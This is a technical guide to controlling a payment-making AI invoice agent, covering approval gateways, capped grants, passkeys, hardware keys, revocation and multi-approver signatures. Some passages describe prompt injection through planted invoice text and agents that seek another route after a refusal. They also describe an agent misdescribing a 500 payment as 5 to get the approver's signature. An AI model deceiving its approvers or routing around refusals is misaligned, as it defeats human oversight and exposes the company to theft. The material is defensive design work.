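In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they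 could do and whether anyone can undo them.

A builder should judge the damage by what a thief could do over a whole weekend, because a single small payment or a single read nearly always looks harmless. For the invoice agent, the policy might look like this:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders for open invoices | Allow, with an hourly limit | The agent needs them, but a thief could copy the whole archive |
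| Pay up to 200 euros to an account the company has paid before | Allow, up to the daily cap | The possible loss is small, and a known supplier can return the money |
| Pay more than 200 euros, or pay a new account | Ask | A transfer to a stranger is hard to recover |
| Change a supplier's account number | Ask | Later payments go to the new account |
| Call a tool whose arguments the gateway does not know | Ask, with a warning | The gateway cannot tell what the tool will do |
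| Change the policy, the limits or the trusted keys | Refuse | The agent never needs this |

The restriction in the second row makes the 4,000 euros much less useful to a thief, because the money can only go to existing suppliers. The company may still have to ask those suppliers to return it.

People stop reading approval prompts when they are asked about everything, even though asking about everything would be simpler. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. User review contributed to 105, and in 80 reports the user had let the agent run without prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. A gateway should therefore not treat twenty approvals in a row as evidence that the officer wants the twenty-first payment approved automatically.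 The practitioners' agents also tended to look for another route after a refusal, so a refused payment has to stay refused whichever tool the agent tries next.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who become more likely to approve with every prompt. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the policy required no approvals, 35% when it required approval for every action, and 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees. Of that 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval and 6 from actions the approver let through. The ranking of the policies depends on how much fatigue is assumed, and the rates are not estimates for real offices. The results suggest that prompting less often helps only if the actions exempted from approval are harmless.

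Letting users write the policy doesn't guarantee a strict one. In Yan's study, one group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later. This group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided each time, though the size of the difference is uncertain because part of the group joined after random assignment had ended. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. For a company, a fixed limit in the gateway is safer than a rule that leaves each decision to a busy officer.

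### What a standing grant costs

A standing grant reduces the number of prompts, but a thief with the agent key can use whatever is left of it. Suppose the officer allows up to eight further payments to Northfield Paper by the end of the month, with a limit of 500 euros each and 2,000 euros in total. The thief can then trigger up to another 2,000 euros of payments without a new signature.

The grant's limits determine how useful that is. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway builds the grant from the approved request and fixes every argument except a capped amount and free text of limited length. The recipient and the account can never vary. The thief could overpay Northfield Paper but not redirect the money, so only someone who controls that account would profit. The grant is also valid for only one session and one tool. A thief who opens a new session with the stolen key cannot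 use the grant, but one who takes over the running session can.

Each limit covers a different risk. The cap on each payment limits the loss from a single mistake, the cap on the total limits the overall loss, and the cap on the number of uses prevents a long series of small payments. The expiry date matters because, as *SoK* points out, payments under an old delegation can remain formally valid after the trust behind it has gone.

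The gateway has to add up the agents' spending itself. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, lets a token include a budget, but that budget applies only to that token, and the program that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. If three agents each hold a token for 500 euros, the company has authorised 1,500. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* avoids this by attaching the budget to the owner's credentials, so that an agent and the helpers it starts all draw on the same amount. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also limits the number of irreversible actions and the accumulated damage in a session, and the agent cannot change either limit.

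Total spending is harder to track when several programs spend at once. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats a budget as authority that agents use up, and aims to preserve the limit through crashes and lost messages, even if some agents have to stop. In the invoice gateway, the conditional update that consumes an approval can also enforce the limit. It should reserve the amount before the payment and release it only when the bank confirms that the payment failed.

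Total payments under grants should also have a limit that no grant can override. In the gateway of Kodathala and colleagues, payments under a grant count towards the limit for the ten-minute window, and exceeding that limit requires a fresh approval. Grants showed no benefit in their simulation of tired approvers, but only because none of its tasks repeated a similar action. An invoice agent that pays the same suppliers every month is a much better case for grants.

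### What the trials and the proof establish

So far the calculation has assumed that the thief cannot change or reuse an approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in scripted trials with a fully compromised agent. They compared an approval for a whole session with one bound to the exact request:

| Attack after the officer has approved | Session approval | Approval bound to the request, full design |
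|---|---|---|
| Replace the arguments | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Present a used approval again, so that an 80-dollar payment runs twice | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Use a standing grant for a new recipient | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A result of zero in 20 trials is by itself compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The evidence is stronger than that because the gateway's checks don't depend on chance. However, the trials used only one fixed technique per scenario, so they cannot rule out that another technique would work.

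The Tamarin proof covers more. Its attacker chooses every request and every word of explanation, sees all the gateway's answers and all the officer's signatures, and can send any message to the gateway in any number of sessions. A thief who has only the agent key can do less than this, so the proof applies to the theft too. It relies on three hypotheses:

- The approver decides from the gateway's facts on the screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
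- Only the approver can register the approver's first key.
- The approval page shows the request that belongs to the challenge it sends to the passkey.

The most important results do not all need them.

| What the proof establishes | Hypotheses needed |
|---|---|
| An approval identifier leads to at most one execution | None |
| A grant never runs more often than its limit | None |
| The approver's device signed the digest of the request that ran, for that identifier | Registration |
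| The approver agreed to the request that ran | All three |
| A payment under a grant keeps to the recipient and the maximum amount the approver accepted | All three |

The researchers removed each hypothesis in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time. For example, without the hypothesis about the explanation, the agent describes a payment of 500 to the attacker as a payment of 5 to Alice, and the approver unknowingly signs the payment of 500.

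The proof is about a model, and it assumes that the hash function and signatures are unbreakable and that the gateway is honest. It does not cover the free text that a grant may leave open, or how often a real officer misreads the screen.

### Separating the secret from its use

The gateway in this scheme still stores a bank credential that works without the officer. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change that. In its Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, the agent proposes an operation, the approver authorises it, and a custodian, which corresponds to the gateway, carries it out. The agent makes its normal call but puts a reference to the bank credential where the secret would go. The reference is useless to a thief.

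The custodian stores the credential in encrypted form and doesn't keep the key that unlocks it. When the officer approves the invoice, the phone signs

*β* = *H*(label ‖ *f* ‖ *H*(*o*)),

where *o* is the operation and *f* a random value that the custodian accepts only once. In the same step, the passkey produces a secret value through an extension of WebAuthn called PRF. The phone turns this value into an unlocking key and sends it to the custodian over an encrypted connection, together with the signature. The custodian checks the signature, decrypts the bank credential, makes the payment and erases the keys from memory. The agent receives only the result.

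Someone who copies the custodian's disk gets an encrypted credential without the key to unlock it. A copy of an ordinary gateway's disk could contain a working bank token. The drawback is that the phone has to send the unlocking key to the custodian in secret. If a company's network equipment decrypts web traffic for inspection, the phone has to add its own layer of encryption.

The officer signs an expiry time and a number of uses, which can be one or unlimited. An unlimited grant weakens the protection because the custodian must keep the unlocking key in memory while the grant is valid, so that it can unlock the credential whenever the agent calls. Someone who breaks into that memory during that time can take the key.

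Yu and colleagues argue, by reduction to standard cryptographic assumptions, that the agent can neither obtain the secret nor cause an operation the approver did not authorise. This guarantee also requires the operation to include every field that affects the result, the phone to display it correctly, and the custodian to add nothing later. They leave a machine-checked proof to future work. In their test, a mediated call took 1.21 milliseconds and a direct call took 0.45. The test used a software substitute for the passkey and excluded the approver's reading time.

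The protocol does not protect against an attacker who controls the custodian while it is working. Each approved operation decrypts the whole store, so one payment could expose every credential in it. Yu and colleagues suggest running the custodian in protected hardware to reduce this risk.

Commercial products are moving toward similar controls. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes Hypr's AgentPass, in which a gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools, the agent starts with no access, and a supervisor approves sensitive operations with a passkey. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the passkey signs the exact request and whether each signature works only once.

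### Which stolen key is enough

A thief with only the approver key can make a payment only if the gateway accepts requests without checking the agent key. The thief must sign a valid challenge, which contains an approval identifier and a nonce that the gateway issues when it accepts a request. If the gateway accepts requests from anyone, the thief can submit a payment of 10,000 euros, receive the identifier and nonce, and sign the challenge. If the gateway checks the agent key first, it rejects the request and issues neither, so the thief has no valid challenge to sign.

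| What the thief has | Gateway accepts requests from anyone | Gateway checks the agent key first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent key only | Reads, small payments up to the cap, unused grants, requests to the officer | The same |
| Approver key only | Any payment the gateway's fixed limits allow | No new requests, but approval of whatever the real agent submits |
| Both keys | Any payment the fixed limits allow | The same |
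| Control of the gateway | Everything the bank credential allows, without any approval | The same |

Checking the agent key is worth doing, but it is a weaker barrier than readers might infer from the table. The invoice agent reads mail from strangers, so a thief with only the approver key can send it a forged invoice, wait for it to submit the payment, and then approve the payment.

A thief with both keys could again take up to 37.8 million euros if the gateway accepts every approved payment. A limit of 50,000 euros a day on all payments, including approved ones, would reduce the maximum loss to 200,000 euros over the four days. Payments above that limit would then need a different procedure, such as a second approver.

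The gateway's list of trusted keys needs as much protection as the approver key. Someone who can add a public key to the list can approve payments with the matching private key, and every signature check will succeed. The same person might also raise the daily cap or edit the policy. The scheme moves most of the risk from the agent's machine to the approver key, the gateway and this list. All three are easier to protect than a program that reads strangers' invoices, but the company has to take deliberate steps to protect them.

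### Responding to a stolen agent key

The order of the response steps matters because the thief may still be active. The company should write down the procedure in advance and make sure somebody can carry out the first two steps on a weekend.

1. Disable the agent key at the gateway and end all its sessions. This stops new requests at once, and nobody needs to know yet how the theft happened.
2. Cancel every pending approval, every approval that the gateway has not yet consumed, and every standing grant for this agent. Some will be genuine, but the officer can approve them again.
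3. Warn the approvers through a channel the agent cannot use, so that they refuse any request still open on their phones.
4. Settle the payments with an unknown outcome. The gateway asks the bank about them with the original idempotency keys, and the company asks the bank to stop or recall the suspicious ones.
5. Compare the gateway's log with the bank's transactions since the last time the key was certainly safe. The review should include small payments, reads and uses of grants. The officer should also look again at everything approved in that period, because a valid signature does not rule out a mistake.
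6. Check the trusted keys, the policy, the limits and the supplier records for changes. If anything suggests that the thief reached the gateway, replace the bank credential and have the bank cancel the old one. Encrypting the old credential again would not help, since a copy would still work. If the approver key may be affected, remove it from the list as well.
7. Find out how the thief got the agent key, and rebuild the agent's machine before issuing a new one. Otherwise the thief may simply copy the replacement.
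8. Restart the agent with a low cap and no standing grants, and submit the waiting invoices as new requests. The check for duplicate invoice numbers should stay on, because some of them may already have been paid.

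## Keeping the approver's key in hardware

Under the approval scheme, the approver's key is a better target than the agent's key. An attacker can copy the approver's key and sign from anywhere, or get the approver's device to sign the wrong request. Hardware that never releases the key prevents copying but protects much less against misuse, because it signs any correctly formatted challenge. The Bybit attackers got the signers' hardware wallets to sign an altered request, so they did not need to copy a key.

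### Copying the key and misusing the device

A copied key works until the company removes the matching public key from the gateway's list. The thief can use it from another country, and nothing unusual appears on the officer's phone.

A thief can misuse a key kept in hardware only while they have access to the officer's device. They also can't stockpile signatures for later, because each signature works only for a request already pending at the gateway. Under the default limits of Kodathala and colleagues, someone who briefly controls the device can sign three pending approvals and then needs new requests.

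The damage malware can do with the key depends on what triggers a signature. If software alone can trigger one, malware can sign as fast as the gateway supplies challenges. If each signature requires a touch, malware has to wait for the officer to touch the device. An officer who approves forty invoices a day gives it at most forty chances, but at 10,000 euros per invoice the loss could still reach 400,000 euros a day. The touch requirement therefore has to be combined with a display that malware cannot alter and a limit on total payments. The limit suggested earlier would cap the loss at 50,000 euros a day.

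NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) call the touch requirement "authentication intent." The user must respond explicitly to each request, which makes it harder for malware on the connected computer to use the key unnoticed. The authenticator itself must enforce this, for example with a button, so a dialog box on the computer is not enough. If the key is on a phone, entering the PIN or scanning a fingerprint to use it must be a separate step from unlocking the phone, which protects the key if somebody picks up the phone unlocked.

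A product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware keys, argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that touching one gives verifiable evidence of who approved an action. That claim is too strong, because a touch doesn't show who made it or what the screen displayed.

### Six places to keep the key

One option is a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip built into many computers. Another is a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them to sign internally, usually for programs that reach it over a network.

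| Storage | Can the key leave? | What triggers a signature | What the device can prove | If it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software file | Yes, by copying the file | Any program that can read the file | Nothing | A backup restores it, but every backup is another copy |
| Synced passkey | Yes, in encrypted form through a cloud account | PIN, fingerprint or face on any synced device | Often only flags, without attestation | Another device or account recovery restores it, possibly for a thief too |
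| Phone's secure hardware, without syncing | No | PIN, fingerprint or face on that phone | Platform attestation, if the app or passkey supports it | The key is gone; the officer needs another registered key |
| TPM | No | A request from software, sometimes with a PIN | TPM key attestation | The key is gone with the computer |
| Security key | No | A touch, plus a PIN or fingerprint if the gateway requires it | The manufacturer's attestation of the model | The key is gone; a finder still needs the PIN or fingerprint |
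| Network HSM | Not if the company has configured it correctly | A request from a program with the right credentials | Depends on the vendor | A second HSM or an encrypted backup takes over, if the company has set one up |

NIST treats a key as non-exportable only if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it where other software cannot read it, and the main processor cannot reprogram that hardware to release it. NIST's guidelines define three assurance levels for logins. The middle level permits synced passkeys, while the highest prohibits them and requires a non-exportable key, authentication intent and resistance to phishing. These rules are for US government services, but they are also a useful benchmark for private companies.

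If the officer's phone and laptop share a cloud account and the invoice agent runs on that laptop, syncing the officer's passkey puts the approver key on the agent's machine. WebAuthn Level 3 helps the gateway prevent this with two flags. "Backup eligible" means the key can be synced, and "backup state" indicates whether it has been. The gateway should check the first flag, since a key that hasn't been synced yet may be synced later. This requires no new devices. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, the standard ratifies passkey behaviour that browsers have shipped since 2024.

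If a company allows synced passkeys, it should manage the cloud accounts and devices itself. NIST requires this of US agencies and says device management should block syncing to unauthorised devices. Access to the stored keys must require two factors, because anyone who gets through the account's recovery process may also get the keys.

A PIN limits what a thief can do with a stolen security key. NIST requires the PIN to have at least four characters, recommends six, and requires the device to disable itself after at most ten wrong attempts in a row. With ten attempts, a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit one. People choose PINs like 123456, so a thief's real chances are higher.

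For the finance officer, a security key held against the phone works well. The phone displays the payment, the key requires a touch, and neither has to connect to the agent's machine. A passkey that cannot leave a company-managed phone is more convenient and nearly as good. But many phones sync ordinary passkeys by default, so the company has to check which kind its phones create.

### What attestation adds

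When someone registers a device, the gateway receives a public key and must check whether the private key is in hardware. The flags cannot prove this because the authenticator sets them itself. In the trials by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway required user verification but still accepted signatures from a program that stood in for the officer's phone. This is reasonable in a test, but an attacker could register the same kind of program in production.

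An attestation is a statement about the device, signed with a key that the manufacturer controls. It can describe the device's model, its security features and the properties of the new key. The device normally sends the attestation at registration, and the gateway checks the signature and compares the model with the company's list of accepted models. Attestation doesn't rule out that the officer is looking at an altered page or that the device is in the wrong hands.

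NIST recommends attestation for federal enterprise systems but advises against demanding it from the public, because few consumer products support it and people turned away might use a weaker method. A finance department is closer to the enterprise case. The company can also buy the security keys and register them in person, since NIST lets an issuer rely on its direct knowledge of a device's characteristics. Attestation is then mainly useful for catching someone who later tries to register a different device.

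A passkey's signed data also contains a counter, which can reveal a copied key. In Ganesan's design, a service revokes an agent's key if its counter fails to increase, because two copies of the key would count separately. This detects the copy only after both have signed, so the thief's first payment may already have gone through. Many synced passkeys don't use the counter.

### A key on the agent's own machine

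Suppose the officer approves payments on the computer that runs the invoice agent, and the approver key is in that computer's TPM. Malware there cannot read the key, but it can request signatures from the chip. Ganesan points out that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process made such a request. The chip may therefore be unable to tell the approval page's requests from the agent's.

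Plugging a security key into the same computer as the agent helps because the agent cannot physically touch the key. But an attacker who controls the computer can show the officer one payment and have the key sign another. NIST notes that a PIN typed on a computer is safe only if the computer has no malware that records keystrokes. The attacker could therefore capture the PIN and control the display, and the officer would touch the key to approve what looks like an ordinary invoice.

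A separate phone should prevent this, but Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from one in their scripted trials either. They compared their full design with a trusted prompt on the agent's machine, with no second device or signature. The success rates were equal in 137 of the 140 combinations of scripted attack and programmed approver. The other three all involved standing grants, which only the phone version offered, so the phone itself did not cause those differences.

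As in the AgentDojo comparison, no attack tampered with the machine's display, so there was no false information for a second screen to correct. The result therefore provides little evidence about compromised computers, which are the main reason for using a phone.

The case for the phone is based on the threat model and the proofs. A phone moves the decision out of reach of malware on the agent's machine, and a third party can verify its signature. By that argument, the phone is worth its drawbacks if the machine may be compromised or if somebody may later have to prove the approval. Both apply to an agent that reads strangers' mail and pays invoices, so a separate phone is still the better choice, although nobody has measured how much it helps. A trial in which the attacker also altered the computer's display would be informative.

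The threat model excludes a compromised phone and assumes that the phone is separate from the agent's laptop. If the officer mirrors the phone's screen on that laptop and can control the phone from there, the agent may be able to control it too.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposes keeping the agent's keys in secure hardware as well. A background program called the Agent Authenticator runs under separate privileges and uses these keys to sign for the agent within limits a person has approved. The design has four kinds of key.

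| Key | Holder | Lifetime | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's passkey device | Long; Ganesan recommends a passkey that cannot leave its device | Signs standing grants and exact approvals |
| Identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Life of the device or cloud environment | Identifies this authenticator |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, one key per agent and service | Until the grant expires or somebody revokes it; one task in the cloud | Signs the agent's requests to that service |
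| Evidence key | The same hardware, separate from the credential keys | Replaced at regular intervals | Signs the record of what the authenticator allowed or refused |

The agent credential key corresponds to the agent key in the invoice scheme. To judge how well such a key is protected, a service would have to understand many vendors' attestation formats, so the design reduces them to four assurance levels. A company could then write a rule such as "publishing software requires AL2 and human approval". The last two columns below are an assessment of each level's protection against copying and misuse.

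| Level | Where the keys are | Copying | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software | Possible | Possible |
| AL1 | A system keystore without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity | Harder | Possible |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with ordinary software around it | Prevented | Possible if malware gets past the software checks |
| AL3 | A protected environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the software that runs it | Prevented | Harder for malware; planted instructions still work |

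Measuring software means hashing it so that the attestation can show which version is running. In the cloud version of the design, the agent's environment receives its keys only if this measurement matches the expected one, so a modified software image gets no keys. But an invoice with planted instructions doesn't change the measured software, and an agent at AL3 can still request a harmful payment. Exact approval is therefore still necessary at every level.

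On a developer's computer, the authenticator signs only for processes it has launched. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this software check. The levels also grade only the agent's side of the system. The approver's key is more valuable, but it is an ordinary passkey with only a recommendation attached.

The proposal has no full implementation, so Ganesan reports no measurements of speed, usability or deployment. The security analysis is informal, with formal proofs planned. The proposal offers a useful vocabulary for writing policies, but a company cannot yet buy an implementation or rely on the proposal's guarantees.

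### Flaws in the chip and in the interface

Hardware designed to protect a key can still leak it. In September 2024, the security firm NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a weakness in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. One step of signing took a different amount of time depending on secret values, so someone with the device, laboratory equipment and enough skill could recover the private key. The weakness affected YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7, among other products.

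Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library in firmware version 5.7, and Infineon has since fixed it. Users cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so an old device stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it. For most companies this was a modest risk, because a thief needed the device and the officer would probably report it missing. A company still needs to know which model and firmware each approver uses.

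The affected chips had passed independent certification, so certification does not rule out flaws, though it reduces the risk. NIST recommends independently tested devices, but even at its highest level, it recommends resistance to this kind of measurement rather than requiring it.

An HSM is more likely to fail through its own interface. It identifies the calling program, often by a password or certificate, and signs what that program sends. An attacker who takes over the program can get signatures without touching the hardware, and the HSM cannot check whether the officer agreed. If the gateway can call the HSM that holds the approver key, it can obtain approval signatures without having the key itself, so the gateway and approver are not separate in practice.

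Many hardware security modules (HSMs) can export encrypted keys for backup. If the settings allow this for the approver key, an attacker who controls the encrypting key can decrypt the exported copy. The company should generate the approver key inside the HSM, allow its use only for signing, and separate the account that requests signatures from the accounts that change settings. It should back up the key only to another HSM with the same restrictions. A rate limit helps against a program that suddenly requests thousands of signatures. The company can also require a quorum of approvers before a request reaches the HSM.

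### When the approver is a program

A program cannot physically touch a security key, so it cannot demonstrate authentication intent as NIST defines it. If it used a software passkey that sets the "user present" flag, the record would falsely show that a user was present. It is better to register the program's key as a separate type, with its own tag in the signed message, so that nobody later mistakes the program's approval for the officer's.

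For invoices, such a program could run on its own machine and compare each stored request with the company's purchase order. It would sign matching payments up to 2,000 euros and leave the rest to the officer. Its key belongs in an HSM or in a protected cloud environment that releases keys only to the expected software, as in Ganesan's design. The cloud environment gives the company some assurance about which program is signing, while an HSM usually checks only a credential that a thief might copy.

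Neither prevents misuse if an attacker deceives or takes over the approved program. Since the program doesn't have to wait for a touch, the gateway has to limit the number and total value of its approvals. With a cap of 5,000 euros in any 24 hours, an attacker who controlled both the program and the agent for the 63-hour weekend could get at most three times that amount, or 15,000 euros, through the program's approvals.

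If the program uses a language model, the model should not have direct access to the key, because text in an invoice might influence its answer. A small program with fixed rules should have that access, check the amount, account and purchase order itself, and treat the model's answer as one further condition. The model can then block a payment, but it cannot approve one that breaks the rules.

### From enrolment to revocation

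The gateway should accept the officer's first key only with a one-time token, such as an enrolment link. NIST's rules for codes that connect a new device to an account are a good model for these links. A code must work only once, expire within ten minutes, and contain at least 112 random bits, or 40 if the user also enters an account name. The rules also forbid sending codes by email, which matters here because the invoice agent may read the same mailbox. An administrator can instead show the officer a QR code in person and watch the registration. The right to issue these links needs the same protection as the list of trusted keys.

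The officer should also register a backup key on the same day. Suppose, for illustration, that each key independently has a 5% chance each year of being lost or broken and a 1% chance of coming under a thief's control. A second key reduces the chance of having no working key from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance that a thief controls at least one from 1% to 1.99%, which matters because the gateway accepts either. Keeping the backup in a safe reduces the added risk.

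Someone who controls the officer's device for a minute could register another key and gain permanent access. Before a key is added, NIST requires the user to log in at the highest level that both the account and the new key support. It also requires a notice through a channel independent of the registration. The invoice gateway's approval screen should state plainly that the officer is adding an approver key, and the gateway could wait a day before accepting the key.

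If the officer loses both keys, recovery becomes the easiest way in for a thief. NIST permits six-digit recovery codes, which are valid for ten minutes if sent by text message or 24 hours if sent by email. These may be adequate for many accounts, but they would make the approver key only as secure as the officer's phone number or mailbox. NIST also allows recovery with saved codes of at least 64 random bits, or by repeating the identity check. A company can do that check in person and issue a new enrolment link, while another approver handles urgent invoices.

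NIST requires a non-biometric alternative wherever a system uses biometrics, and Gervais asks what that alternative may approve. If an officer's fingerprint sensor fails, a PIN on the same security key is fine. A code sent by text message should not release the same payments, because it is not bound to the request.

When the officer reports a device missing, the company must be able to disable the device's key immediately. Passkeys have no central revocation list because each service stores the public keys registered with it, so the company must revoke the key at every gateway, in Frankfurt as well as Dublin. Deleting a synced passkey from one phone is not enough, because other copies may remain.

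Revoking the key must also stop approvals that the gateway has not yet consumed. One database transaction can do both:

```
BEGIN
  UPDATE approver_keys
     SET status = 'revoked', revoked_at = database_time()
   WHERE id = 'K-17'
  UPDATE approvals SET status = 'expired'
   WHERE approver = 'officer-3'
     AND status IN ('pending', 'approved')
  UPDATE grants SET status = 'revoked'
   WHERE approver = 'officer-3'
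COMMIT
```

A worker that verifies a signature has to lock the key's row while it checks the key's status and saves the approval. Otherwise it could read "active" just before the revocation and save "approved" just after it. Each statement in the transaction must also see the latest saved data. If another worker has already consumed an approval, revocation comes too late and the company has to ask the bank to stop the payment.

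The transaction also cancels requests that the officer signed with the backup key, so the agent has to submit those invoices again. The gateway should archive the old public key and mark it as revoked, because an auditor needs it to verify earlier approvals. The signature contains no reliable time of signing, so the auditor also needs the gateway's record of when it accepted each approval.

### Checks for a reviewer

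A reviewer should run these checks on a test gateway with the same settings as the real one, and separately inspect the real gateway's list of trusted keys.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Match every trusted key with a person or program, a device model and a registration record | No key is unexplained, and no model has a known unfixed flaw |
| Try to register a software authenticator that sets all the required flags | The gateway refuses it, or only an administrator who has seen the device can complete the registration |
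| Try to register a passkey marked as backup eligible | The gateway follows the company's policy on synced keys |
| Open the approval page on the agent's machine | The machine offers no approver key and cannot control the officer's phone |
| Start two approvals and touch the device once | The device produces one signature |
| Use an enrolment link twice, after it has expired, and with only the agent key | Every attempt fails |
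| Add a backup key | The officer has to use the existing key and receives a separate notice |
| Recover an account after the loss of both keys | No code passes through a mailbox or phone number that the agent can read |
| Ask the HSM to export the key, then to sign from the gateway's account | The HSM refuses and logs both requests |
| Send the program approver a payment without a purchase order, then enough valid ones to exceed its cap | It signs nothing for the first, and the gateway stops the rest at the cap |
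| Revoke a key while one request is pending and another is approved | Neither leads to a payment at any gateway |
| Verify an old approval after revocation | The signature is still valid, and the record shows that the gateway accepted it before the revocation |

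## Requiring several approver keys

A thief with the agent key and one officer's approver key can release any payment within the gateway's fixed limits. If the gateway requires signatures from two of three officers, the thief also has to get another approver key or deceive another officer. How much this helps depends mainly on whether one event can compromise several keys.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

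Suppose that in a given year a thief gets control of any particular officer's key with probability *p* = 0.02, and that the thefts are independent. If the gateway requires *t* of *n* keys, the probability that the thief controls enough of them is

Σ (*n* choose *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *t* to *n*,

where "*n* choose *j*" is the number of ways to pick *j* keys out of *n*. For two of three, this gives 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.00118. If each officer is reachable 90% of the time, the same formula with *p* = 0.9 gives the chance that enough officers can answer. All of these probabilities are assumptions.

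| Rule | Thief controls enough keys | The same, plus a shared failure of 0.005 | Enough officers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.02 | 0.0249 | 0.90 |
| Any one of three | 0.0588 | 0.0635 | 0.999 |
| Two of two | 0.0004 | 0.0054 | 0.81 |
| Two of three | 0.00118 | 0.0062 | 0.972 |
| Three of five | 0.000078 | 0.0051 | 0.991 |

A company that registers three officers and lets each approve alone nearly triples its risk of theft. Compared with a single key, requiring approval from two of the three cuts a thief's chance of success by a factor of 17, and payments wait less often for an absent officer.

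The third column adds a 0.005 probability that a single event gives the thief every key. This event accounts for most of the risk. Requiring three of five keys instead of two of three would reduce the risk by a factor of 15 without the shared event, but with it the risk falls only from 0.0062 to 0.0051. Separating the existing three keys well enough to halve the shared risk would lower the total to 0.0037, a larger reduction than adding two officers provides.

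Shared failures can come from a chip flaw common to all the officers' devices, from one administrator who can enrol keys for everyone, or from a shared approval page, as in the Bybit theft. The company can buy different models of security key and require two administrators for enrolment. It can also give one officer a separate display program, on another server, that reads the stored request and computes the digest itself. No arrangement of keys helps if the officers collude. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) points out that bribing or coercing enough members defeats every such design, because the threshold relies on the members being independent.

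### Mistaken approvals under a quorum

A thief with only the agent key has to rely on the officers' mistakes. How a quorum affects the thief's chances depends on what a refusal does. The table uses three of the error rates from the weekend calculation and assumes that all three officers receive the request and make mistakes independently.

| Error rate | One officer | Two of three, refusals ignored | Two of three, first refusal final |
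|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| 24.2% | 24.2% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| 55.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 30.3% |

If the gateway ignores refusals and waits for two approvals, the thief needs only two of the three officers to approve by mistake. When each officer wrongly approves more than half of the thief's requests, this is worse than asking one officer. The gateway should therefore treat the first refusal as final, as the state table for approvals already specifies. A thief with one approver key can then block payments by refusing them, but this does less harm than letting fraudulent payments through.

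Officers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a good forgery can deceive several people who see the same screen. An officer who knows that a colleague has already approved may also check less carefully, so the gateway should hide each officer's decision from the others until the request is settled.

### Splitting a key into shares

With a multisignature, each officer has a separate key and the verifier counts the signatures. Some schemes that combine everyone's signatures into one, such as MuSig2, are also called multisignatures. With a threshold signature, there is one public key, and each officer holds a share of the matching private key. The shares usually come from Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the secret in a polynomial.

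Take the secret 5 and the polynomial *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, with all arithmetic modulo 11, so that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The three holders receive

*f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 = 0, *f*(3) = 14 = 3.

Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can find *f*(0), which is the secret. Each multiplies their share by a weight that depends only on who takes part. For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3). Modulo 11, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, so the weights are 7 and 5:

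7 · 8 + 5 · 3 = 71 = 5.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1, but each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point. A quorum of three needs a polynomial with an *x*² term, and a quorum of *t* needs one of degree *t* − 1. Real schemes work the same way with numbers of about 256 bits.

If the officers combined their shares to rebuild the key, whoever did the calculation would have the whole key and could sign anything. With a threshold signature, each officer uses their share to compute part of a signature, and only these parts are combined.

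### FROST step by step

This works especially well for Schnorr signatures. They use a public value *g* whose powers are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse in a large enough group. With private key *a* and public key *P* = *g*^*a*, the signer picks a secret random number *k*, publishes *R* = *g*^*k*, and hashes *R*, *P* and the message to get a number *q*. The signature is *R* and *z* = *k* + *q* · *a*. Anyone can check that *g*^*z* = *R* · *P*^*q*. Signing only multiplies the private key by a public number and adds, so the holders can do the same with weighted shares and get the same total.

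FROST turns this into a two-round protocol. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it as RFC 9591, which is informational, not a standard. A coordinator, which could be the gateway, passes messages between the holders but has no share and cannot sign.

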